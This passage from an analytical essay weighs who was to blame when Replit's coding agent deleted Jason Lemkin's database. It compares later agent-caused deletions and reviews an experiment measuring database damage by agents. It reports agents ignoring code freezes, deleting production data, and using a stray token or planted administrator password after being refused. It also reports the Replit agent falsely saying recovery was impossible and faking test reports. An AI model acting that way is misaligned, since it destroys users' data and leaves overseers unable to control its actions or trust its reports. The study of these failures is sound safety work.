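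This was fairly unlikely in Lemkin's case. Masad contacted him on the morning of 18 July and knew that backups existed, so Replit would probably have corrected the mistake within hours. A customer without Lemkin's audience could not have counted on a message from the chief executive.

The agent's mistaken claim was persuasive enough that others repeated it after Lemkin had posted that the rollback worked. On 23 July, five days after his post, Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. Athrappully wrote the same day that Lemkin could not roll back the changes.

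## How much of the blame belongs to the user

Many of the programmers who read Lemkin's posts blamed Lemkin. Put together, their case runs:

1. Lemkin let an unreliable agent work on live data.
2. He kept no backup of his own.
3. He carried on after the agent had broken earlier freezes.
4. He believed the agent about recovery, although Replit's manual described a rollback that covered databases.
5. A competent person would have foreseen the loss.
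6. So the loss was his fault.

The case for blaming the user combines points from several critics. In frontpage's copy of the Hacker News thread, codechicago277 put the fault "entirely with the human operator" for connecting a model to a production database, especially without backups. Maxbond called giving a model write access to a production database "malpractice" and pointed out that earlier freezes had already failed. The Stack suspected a "failure to rtfm", meaning that the user had not read the manual. The security writer Davi Ottenheimer repeated that phrase in flyingpenguin's *Failure to RTFM Leads to Viral Integrity Vibe Breach by Replit* and wrote that "the predictable happened".

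The Hacker News commenters were reacting to Lemkin's posts on X. The Stack also had Masad's statement and Replit's quick-start guide, but not Lemkin's prompts. Ottenheimer's short post is mostly quotations from The Stack, so it adds an opinion but no evidence. Still, Lemkin himself described most of the conduct they criticise, and he had little reason to make himself look careless.

### The premises and the replies

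Replit connected the model to the database, although Codechicago277 wrote as if Lemkin had done it. According to the Fast Company article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin built the whole application on Replit and used the database that came with it. Customers had a single database by default, and they wouldn't attach a second one unless they knew they needed it. But on 13 July the agent overwrote Lemkin's data without asking, and from then on he knew that it could damage records he cared about, whatever he believed about preview and production.

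Lemkin has admitted that he made no manual backups. On Hacker News, nextaccountic argued that everyone needs them because a typing mistake could have destroyed the same data. The 2,400 records would have fit in a spreadsheet, so Lemkin could have kept a copy without a programmer's help. But a backup only limits a loss, and Replit's checkpoints turned out to serve as one, so the lack of his own copy led to some frightening hours but no lost records. Going without one was still a risk, because he didn't know on 17 July that a rollback would work.

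The third premise has the most support. Maxbond wrote that the system "did them the courtesy of groaning and creaking before collapsing". The warnings included overwritten data as well as unwanted code edits, which alone might not have suggested that the agent would empty a database. Lemkin responded by writing the standing order in replit.md and starting to isolate each day's changes. Those precautions failed, and he went on using the same agent on the same records. According to maxbond, he eventually gave the agent a copy of the database that it could safely delete. A non-coder could apparently have done that before the loss too, though it is much easier to think of afterwards.

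The fourth premise is wrong about what Lemkin did. He may have believed the agent at first, but he tried the rollback anyway. The Stack's article quotes Masad's statement of 20 July, so it appeared after Lemkin had posted that the rollback worked. The article left out the successful rollback, which is the fact that most weakens its criticism.

Lemkin could probably have found the right answer sooner. In an article on the database supplier's website, online by 12 July, Soto wrote that each saved version included code and data. Lemkin relied at first on the vendor's own agent, which many customers would treat as a help desk. That was reasonable on the first day of the project, but much less so after the agent had spent several days inventing people and giving false test reports. He conceded as much to Fortune, but added that even if he had known better, "the same things would have happened".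 In his view, more scepticism would not have prevented the deletion, though it would have spared him the fright.

Whether a competent person would have foreseen the loss depends on what they are competent at. Experienced developers who had used coding agents told TechTarget that Lemkin's experience didn't surprise them. Hindsight can make a loss look predictable, but maxbond's argument that a model with write access will eventually do damage doesn't depend on it. A programmer can work that out in advance, but Replit was not selling mainly to programmers.

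### Who Replit was selling to

The Register reports that Replit used social media to promote the story of an operations manager "with 0 coding skills" whose software had saved his company $145,000. Masad had described the strategy to the news site Semafor six months before the deletion. In *Replit CEO on AI breakthroughs*, Albergotti (2025) wrote that the company's latest customers were people who didn't know the first thing about code, and quoted Masad as saying, "We don't care about professional coders anymore." Some readers took this as an insult to Replit's own engineers, but others in the Hacker News discussion of the article pointed out that he was talking about the target market, which is clearly right in context. A companion article, *An AI coding company on how computers as we know it will* (Albergotti, 2025), also describes a shift from serving developers to serving people who know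 very little about coding.

In the January interview, Masad urged non-coders to learn to use AI tools, and Albergotti credits him with "Amjad's Law", that the return on learning some code doubles every six months. But he also described the work that Replit spared them. Someone using Claude directly would have to rent a server from Amazon and install Git and Python, and by that stage, he said, "most people are just gone". A customer who pays to avoid that work will naturally leave the database as the vendor set it up.

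Semafor reports that by May 2025 Masad was repeating a remark from founders who had built for three months without hiring anyone: "We think of Replit as our CTO." He added that companies could not yet do without any engineers. A chief technology officer normally keeps unfinished work away from live data, so founders who gave Replit that role would have had nobody else to notice that the development and production databases were the same.

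Replit's best-known promise was its slogan, "The safest place for vibe coding". Replit's *Built-In Security for every Stage* presents the slogan alongside features that protect secret keys and block outside attacks. A defender of the company could argue that it promised security against hackers and leaks but never offered protection against its own agent.

That reading is too narrow. According to Plushcap, Replit was already protecting key files from accidental erasure by its agent, so the company counted such accidents as a safety matter. In a blog post online by April 2025, Replit described its applications as "secure, by default" so that customers could "focus on creating". In the same post, Replit cited research in which programmers with AI assistants were 3.5 times more likely to overestimate the security of their code, and said the trend among vibe-coded applications was even more concerning.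 Replit therefore knew that people in its market tended to feel safer than they were.

In Platformer's *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself*, Masad also recalls engineers warning him that he would "get people in trouble" by encouraging them to build insecure applications without learning to code. He answered that AI could solve any problem it created. The engineers were worried about insecure software rather than deleted data, but they foresaw that customers without training would not recognise the risks they were taking.

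On Hacker News, the commenter croes linked to the Semafor interview and concluded that nobody can blame non-professionals for not acting like professionals. This is a good reply to the fifth premise but only a partial one to the third, because nobody needs professional training to notice that an agent keeps ignoring instructions.

### Contribution, foresight and responsibility

Codechicago277 combines three judgements about a person's part in a loss in the word "entirely". People contribute to a loss if acting differently would have prevented or reduced it. They could foresee it if they knew enough to expect it, or could easily have found out. They are responsible for it if they also failed to take the care others could fairly demand of someone in their position, which lawyers call the standard of care.

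Two hypothetical people use Replit in July 2025 to build a booking system. One is a professional engineer, and the other owns a bicycle shop and is following Replit's tutorial. Both type the same prompts, keep the database's default settings, make no backup and tell the agent to freeze the code. The agent breaks the freeze once, and they reprimand it and keep working. The next day it empties the bookings table.

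The engineer and the shop owner contributed equally to the loss. If either had stopped after the freeze was broken, the bookings would have survived that day. But the engineer knows that a typed instruction does not restrict access, and could have found in a minute that `DATABASE_URL` pointed to the live data. The shop owner has probably never heard of a development database. In the Replit forum thread *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, one participant wrote that such practices are "second nature" to software people, but non-technical users need more support to understand them.

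The engineer is therefore more responsible, though the two did the same things. If a client had paid for the booking system, the engineer would also have had a duty to protect the client's data. The developer Alexey Grigorev judged himself by a similar standard after an agent erased his production system. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish.

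A driver doesn't need to understand hydraulics to stop using a car whose brakes failed yesterday. Similarly, the shop owner has reason to stop using the agent after seeing it break the freeze. But the driver knows to call a garage, while the shop owner knows only that something is wrong, not which precaution would help, and is likely to ask the agent. It would be fair to expect the shop owner to pause, export the bookings or contact Replit, but not to set up a second database.

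Lemkin falls between the shop owner and the engineer. Fortune's first report opened by calling the project a software engineer's experiment, but he did not code. He wasn't a typical beginner either. Replit's later customer story describes him as a two-time founder of business software companies who sold the last one to Adobe. By his own account, a chief technology officer had taught him never to touch the production database, so he knew the rule, but he may not have known that Replit's design broke it. That makes him more responsible than the shop owner, particularly after 13 July, and less responsible than an engineer who could have inspected that design.

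Lemkin's share of the blame also depends on what he stood to lose. The Stack asked whether anyone should use an agent in a serious project without robust backups or a staging environment, but it also called Lemkin's application a pet project. These criticisms are in tension, because taking risks with a pet project can be reasonable. In a later SaaStr article, Lemkin accepts that people who are "just tinkering" can get away with testing in production until they have real users. That excuse only partly applies to him, since he had announced that he was building a commercial product and was upset to lose the data. But the application had no users, so he was mainly risking his own work.

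Lemkin now holds users to a stricter standard, saying that they must separate development from production and that non-technical founders must learn the disciplines around coding, if not coding itself. The SaaStr workshop write-up advises people who handle sensitive data without security expertise not to vibe code at all. It also lists his five biggest mistakes, of which only one, trusting the agent's claims without checking, is on the critics' list. He drew these lessons from the loss, so they are poor evidence of what he should have known beforehand. Replit also now features him as a customer in its marketing, and it suits the company for him to expect more of users.

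None of this reduces Replit's responsibility by a matching amount, because blame is not a fixed sum that the parties must divide. If a hotel leaves a balcony railing loose and a guest leans on it after feeling it wobble, the guest is careless, but the hotel is just as negligent as it would have been with a careful guest. CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project Amid Data Wipe, Fake Accounts* quotes the security officer Richard Bird, who called it "unconscionable" to add separate databases only after 30 million users had signed up. He could be right even if every premise about Lemkin were true.

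### Whether the agent can be the culprit

Some people object that blaming only Lemkin or Replit excuses the tool. On Hacker News, AlphaEsponjosus insisted that a machine had made a decision against its instructions. In the same thread, Ecstatify wrote that blaming such systems as if they were people makes no sense, because they are tools working within their programming. Mjr00 took a middle position, arguing that people who say "the AI did it" are acknowledging the tools' limitations. Stetrain pointed out that Lemkin went further by accusing the agent of lying and making it write an apology to his team.

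Mjr00's version accepts the valid part of the objection, which is that the agent's behaviour was a cause of the loss. An agent that ignores instructions is a worse product than one that follows them, even if the user was careless and the platform badly designed. But the agent can be a cause without being to blame. When a frayed cable starts a fire, investigators ask who made and installed it, and a complaint about the agent's conduct is likewise a complaint about Anthropic and Replit.

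The opposite objection is that calling the agent a liar hides the role of the people who gave it access. Press coverage partly supports this objection. CPO Magazine opens with an AI that "went rogue" and tried to cover up its mistakes, and Bird describes the missing controls only near the end, so a reader who stopped early would blame a malicious machine. The agent also can't give a refund or change how Replit stores data, so anger at it is useful only if it reaches the company.

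Calling the agent a liar doesn't always shift blame away from people. In a later SaaStr article, Lemkin calls it a "pathological liar", adds that this is okay, and tells readers to verify everything themselves, which gives users more to do. The accusation becomes an evasion when it replaces the question of who allowed the agent to write to the records, as it largely did in Lemkin's first posts.

### Disagreements about facts and about standards

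Some of these disputes would end if the right records came out. Others would continue among people who agreed on every event.

| Question | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did Lemkin know that the agent was working on his only copy of the records? | Fact | His prompts after the overwriting of 13 July |
| Did Replit's manual describe database rollback before the deletion? | Fact | A dated copy of the quick-start guide |
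| Did Replit warn users that the agent could alter live data? | Fact | The screens and tutorials of July 2025 |
| How many ignored instructions should make a user stop? | Standard of care | Agreement on what ordinary customers can be expected to notice |
| May a company that advertises safety expect its customers to keep backups? | Standard of care | Agreement on what the advertising promised |
| How much must a person learn before storing real records? | Standard of care | Agreement on who bears the cost of making software easy |

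A log showing that Lemkin had approved the command that deleted the database would nearly settle the question of blame if he were an engineer. If he were a shop owner who couldn't understand the approval message, it would still be unclear whether pressing "yes" counted as permission. Cthulhu_, a Hacker News commenter, recalled that Windows Vista asked for approval so often that most people agreed without reading.

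## What later deletions and experiments suggest about the causes

Other people have since lost data to coding agents, and their cases provide a rough test of the competing explanations. If similar losses occur with other models, platforms and users, the factors they share become more plausible causes of the Replit deletion, and those peculiar to Replit become less so. This is John Stuart Mill's method of agreement, which is most useful for ruling factors out. For example, if an expert loses a database in much the same way as a beginner, inexperience can't be necessary for such a loss.

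The main weakness of this evidence is that outsiders can compare only the losses that somebody made public. Thousands of people may give agents the same access every day without losing anything, and few of them write about it. A factor present in every published loss may therefore be just as common among users who lose nothing. Many losses are probably reported only on support forums. One example is *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a mid-2026 thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor. The person who replied called the scenario "familiar" and explained that certain quotation marks can make the path in a Windows delete command collapse to the root of the drive.

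### Three more deletions

Anuraag Gupta lost his files within days of Lemkin's loss, while trying Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. A Mashable report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* describes him as a product lead at a security firm, not a developer. He asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the command to create the new folder failed, and the agent went on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file. If the files were a.txt, b.txt and c.txt and the missing folder were `new`, each file in turn would become `new` and overwrite the one before, leaving only the contents of c.txt.

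Gupta's case is better documented than Lemkin's. The AI Incident Database entry *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to what it calls a purported record of the full session. Gupta's explanation of how the deletion happened is less solid. In a Hacker News thread copied on frontpage, a commenter quotes his caveat that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the analysis with AI help.

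Alexey Grigorev, the developer who blamed himself for over-relying on an agent, lost much more in February 2026. He runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering, and described the deletion of its course platform in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He was using Anthropic's Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and records what it has created in a "state file". Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create it again.

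Grigorev stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from the old computer, and the agent unpacked it, replacing the current state file with the one for the live platform. The agent then ran `terraform destroy`, which removes everything listed in the state file. This deleted the database, which held two and a half years of student submissions, along with its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

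The third case is PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company Railway, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage domain names. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

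Crane published his post about 30 hours later, believing that his newest usable backup was three months old. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, reports that Railway then recovered all the data. The two accounts disagree about who was at fault for the token's broad access. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but conceded that the design led people towards the broadest kind. This reply doesn't address Crane's other complaint, that tokens could not be limited by operation, so that one made for domain names could not delete a disk.

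| | Replit | Gemini CLI | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or product | Replit's agent, reportedly on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Google's Gemini CLI | Claude Code | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| User's skill | Founder who did not code | Product lead, not a developer | Engineer who teaches Terraform | Founder of a software company |
| Instruction | No changes without permission | Rename a folder and move its contents | Delete only the duplicates | A staging task, with standing rules against destructive git commands |
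| Access | The application's only database | Files on the user's computer | The live cloud infrastructure | A token for the whole Railway account |
| Command | Unknown; the agent named a schema push | A failed `mkdir`, then `move` | `terraform destroy` | `volumeDelete` |
| Backups | In the platform's database history | None known | Snapshots deleted with the database; hidden copy at Amazon | With the volume, according to Crane; also offsite at Railway |
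| How the data came back | Rollback, within about a day | It did not | Amazon restored a snapshot | Railway recovered it |

### What the cases have in common

A defect specific to the models Lemkin used cannot explain all four losses, because one involved a Google model and PocketOS used a much newer version of Claude. Three of the four agents ran on Claude, but we can't tell whether that is disproportionate without knowing what share of all coding agents did.

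The later deletions didn't all involve disobedience either. Gupta's agent was attempting the task he had set. Rootly's later interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, reports that Grigorev had told his agent not to touch production. But he also saw the destroy command coming and let it run. The PocketOS agent most clearly went beyond its task, because nobody had asked it to delete anything. However, the rule it quoted in its confession concerned destructive git commands, which don't include deleting a volume. Lemkin's written freeze had a similar gap because it didn't mention databases.

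In the three other cases, the agent issued a command that would have been reasonable if the system had been in a different state. Gupta's new folder did not exist, Grigorev's state file no longer described the duplicates, and the PocketOS volume was not confined to staging. The same kind of error would explain Lemkin's loss if, for example, the agent ran a test that clears its tables without checking whether the database held real records. This pattern makes a mistake somewhat more likely than defiance in his case too, but the evidence for the pattern is uneven. Grigorev worked out what had happened to his state file, whereas the only source for what the PocketOS agent assumed is its own confession, which deserves no more trust than the Replit agent's claim that it "panicked".

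The DataTalks.Club deletion seriously weakens the argument that Lemkin's inexperience was to blame. Grigorev told Rootly that he knew Terraform well enough to make changes if someone woke him at night, and he still lost everything. His expertise may even have contributed, since he named overconfidence as his remaining problem. But the case doesn't support the argument that users are blameless. Claude had advised him to keep the new website separate, and he rejected that advice to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He was also running the agent in a mode that skipped permission checks. He had more control over the conditions of his loss than Lemkin did.

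In all four cases the agent had access to what it deleted, but any deletion requires that, so how the agent got access is more informative. Replit supplied it by default, Grigorev chose to combine two projects, and Crane stored a token without knowing how much access it gave. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, which Lemkin's application lacked, but the token let the agent bypass that separation. Replit's later separation of its development and production databases therefore protects production only as long as the agent cannot find a credential for it.

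The location of the backups best explains why only some of the losses were permanent. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all recovered their data from copies that their agents had not destroyed. Gupta had no such copy, as far as anyone knows, and his files stayed lost.

These cases also show that a user can wrongly believe the data is gone without an agent saying so. Grigorev could see an entry for the previous night's backup, but when he clicked on it, the backup did not appear in Amazon's console. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's deletion made the backups look unavailable in its interface. The Replit case was unusual because the false claim came from the agent.

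After the deletions, the people responsible mostly changed the systems around the model. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion requested through its API. Grigorev turned on deletion protection, began keeping backups outside Terraform's control, and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. These changes are weak evidence about causes, for the same reason that Replit's changes are.

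### A controlled test of database mistakes

The four cases differ in too many ways for a comparison to measure how much each factor matters, but an experiment can hold most things constant. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports a two-part experiment using an invented shop with production and staging data.

In the first part they left the model out. A script made 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting rows without a condition, in four database systems: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. They repeated these under five kinds of protection:

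- the account that the vendor's quick-start guide provides;
- a restricted account, following the vendor's advice on minimum privileges;
- the ordinary account behind a simple filter for dangerous commands;
- the ordinary account behind a stronger filter;
- the restricted account together with the stronger filter.

They also ran the mistakes with and without a backup.

In the second part, six small open-weight models (which anyone can download) acted as agents on nine database systems, in 9,468 trials. The tasks contained traps that the prompts did not mention. In one task the agent was prompted to free disk space, and in another to fix a failing report. The agents had either the ordinary or the restricted account, and no prepared backup.

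To measure damage, Kaya and colleagues marked every 50th production record as protected. Software compared the database before and after each trial and ignored the agent's own report. A trial counted as a permanent loss if a protected record had disappeared or changed in a way the task did not justify, and the database's own recovery features could not restore it. The table gives the share of trials with such a loss for the four main models. Almost every figure is based on 432 trials. The last two columns leave out trials that lost only a backup copy of the orders table.

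| Database | Any permanent loss, ordinary account | Any permanent loss, restricted account | Original records lost, ordinary account | Original records lost, restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
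| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | Not applicable | 6.3% | Not applicable |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |

The effect of recovery is clearest on Cassandra, which automatically saves a copy before anyone empties or drops a table. Agents with the ordinary account destroyed protected records there in 14.4 per cent of trials, about as often as on PostgreSQL, but all of those losses were reversible. In the scripted part, 17 of 21 mistakes on PostgreSQL caused permanent loss without a backup, and none did with one. The scripted result mostly confirms that the vendors' backup instructions work, because the researchers made each backup just before the mistake.

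Restricted access helped less than the second and third columns suggest. On PostgreSQL, the system Replit uses, it cut losses from 59 trials to 22, but agents lost original records in 21 trials with each account. The restricted account could not drop or empty a whole table, but it could still delete rows. About half of the losses of original records came from an instruction, hidden in a support note, to delete cancelled orders. In the disk-space task, when PostgreSQL blocked the agent from emptying or dropping a table, the agent then deleted rows from it in 6 of 36 pairs of trials. A restricted account like this would have stopped a destructive schema push on Lemkin's database, but not an unbounded delete. It would also have prevented the agent from making the schema changes needed to build his application.

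The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database. With the ordinary account, permanent losses ranged from 3.0 to 16.8 per cent across the four models, a spread of 13.8 percentage points. The spread across the nine databases was 15.5 points, or 1.13 times as large, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.96 to 2.39, so neither choice clearly mattered more. For attempted damage, Kaya and colleagues first got a ratio of 4.1, but their count included deletions that the tasks had requested and missed some updates. When they corrected for the missed updates and looked only at the tasks with traps, the ratio fell to 1.9, with an interval that included 1.

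The researchers also left an administrator's password in one of the application's tables. With restricted accounts, the main models saw the password in 106 trials and used it in 24, usually after the database had refused a command. This makes the PocketOS agent's use of a stray token look less unusual. Agents misreported the damage less often. Of 616 written reports from damaging trials, at least 26 missed or denied the change. Another 123 damaging trials ended without a report, nearly always because the agent had run out of turns.

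One task included a code freeze. The prompt told the agent to change nothing and to count the cancelled orders, and the agents lost no protected records in 324 trials with the ordinary account. This is weak evidence that a typed freeze works, because the agents also lost essentially nothing on simple read-only tasks without one. Lemkin's agent was under a freeze but also had an application to repair. The experiment would need to add a freeze to the failing-report task to reproduce that conflict.

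### How far the experiment applies to Replit

Kaya and colleagues warn that the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents happened at the platform and infrastructure layer, while their experiment measures what happens inside the database. The warning clearly fits `terraform destroy` and `volumeDelete`, which remove a database from outside. It fits the Replit deletion less well, because every plausible cause of Lemkin's loss, including a schema push, works by sending commands to the database, which is what they tested. The warning does apply to the restore, because Lemkin recovered his data through Replit's platform and not through PostgreSQL.

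Better reasons for caution are that all six models were small enough to run on a laptop and that none was a commercial coding product. Each database also had only 36 versions of the tasks, which the researchers repeated with different models and random seeds, so 432 trials provide much less independent evidence than 432 different tasks would. The researchers also make a database tool themselves, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published their records.

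The largest gap is that nobody tested an agent with no route to production, which is the arrangement Replit has since adopted. In every version of the experiment, the agent could reach both staging and production through the same account. When the script ran a staging clean-up against production by mistake, none of the five kinds of protection stopped it. Kaya and colleagues searched for earlier work and found no published study that compared databases or their settings by the damage an agent's mistake caused.

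In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviews a much wider literature, including 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, and concludes that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. The chapter on isolation describes a database incident in which the data and its backups sat in one "failure domain", meaning that a single fault could destroy both. Jarmak notes that a warning in the prompt does not remove any of an agent's capabilities, and argues that engineers can put controls in place before anyone has measured how common a failure is. This is sensible advice about prevention, since an agent without a route to production cannot delete it directly. But it does not establish how often isolation would prevent a loss in practice, when agents find stray credentials and users keep their only records in development.

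### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would give several models the same unfinished application, with about 2,400 records, a code freeze written in the project file and a fault to repair. The agent would work on the live database in half the sessions and on a copy in the rest. Half the agents would also have accurate instructions for restoring the data, and the others would have none. After any loss, a person who knew nothing about databases would follow the agent's advice.

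The chance that a session ends in permanent loss is *a × r × u*, where *a* is the chance that the agent issues a destructive command, *r* is the chance that such a command reaches the only real records, and *u* is the chance that the user then fails to recover them. If *a* is 10 per cent, *r* is 100 per cent with a shared database, and *u* is 20 per cent, two sessions in a hundred would end in permanent loss. A model that issued half as many destructive commands would reduce that to one in a hundred. Separate databases that let only one such command in 20 reach the real records would reduce it to one in a thousand.

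A permanent loss can't be divided into fixed percentages caused by the model, the access and the recovery, because the three chances multiply. If any one chance were zero, there would be no permanent loss. The experiment could still show which change prevents the most harm, but the researchers would have to test every combination because one factor can alter another. An agent that meets a barrier may look for a way around it, as some did with the planted password, and an agent that knows a restore is easy may be less careful.

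The experiment would need many sessions. If none of 300 sessions with separate databases ended in a loss, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. Three models, two kinds of access and two kinds of recovery make 12 combinations, so running 300 sessions of each would take 3,600 sessions. A further set should keep all the real records in the development database, as Lemkin may have done, to test how much separating the databases helps someone who has not yet published their app. Without Replit's logs, the experiment could estimate how such losses usually happen, but it could not identify which command emptied Lemkin's tables.
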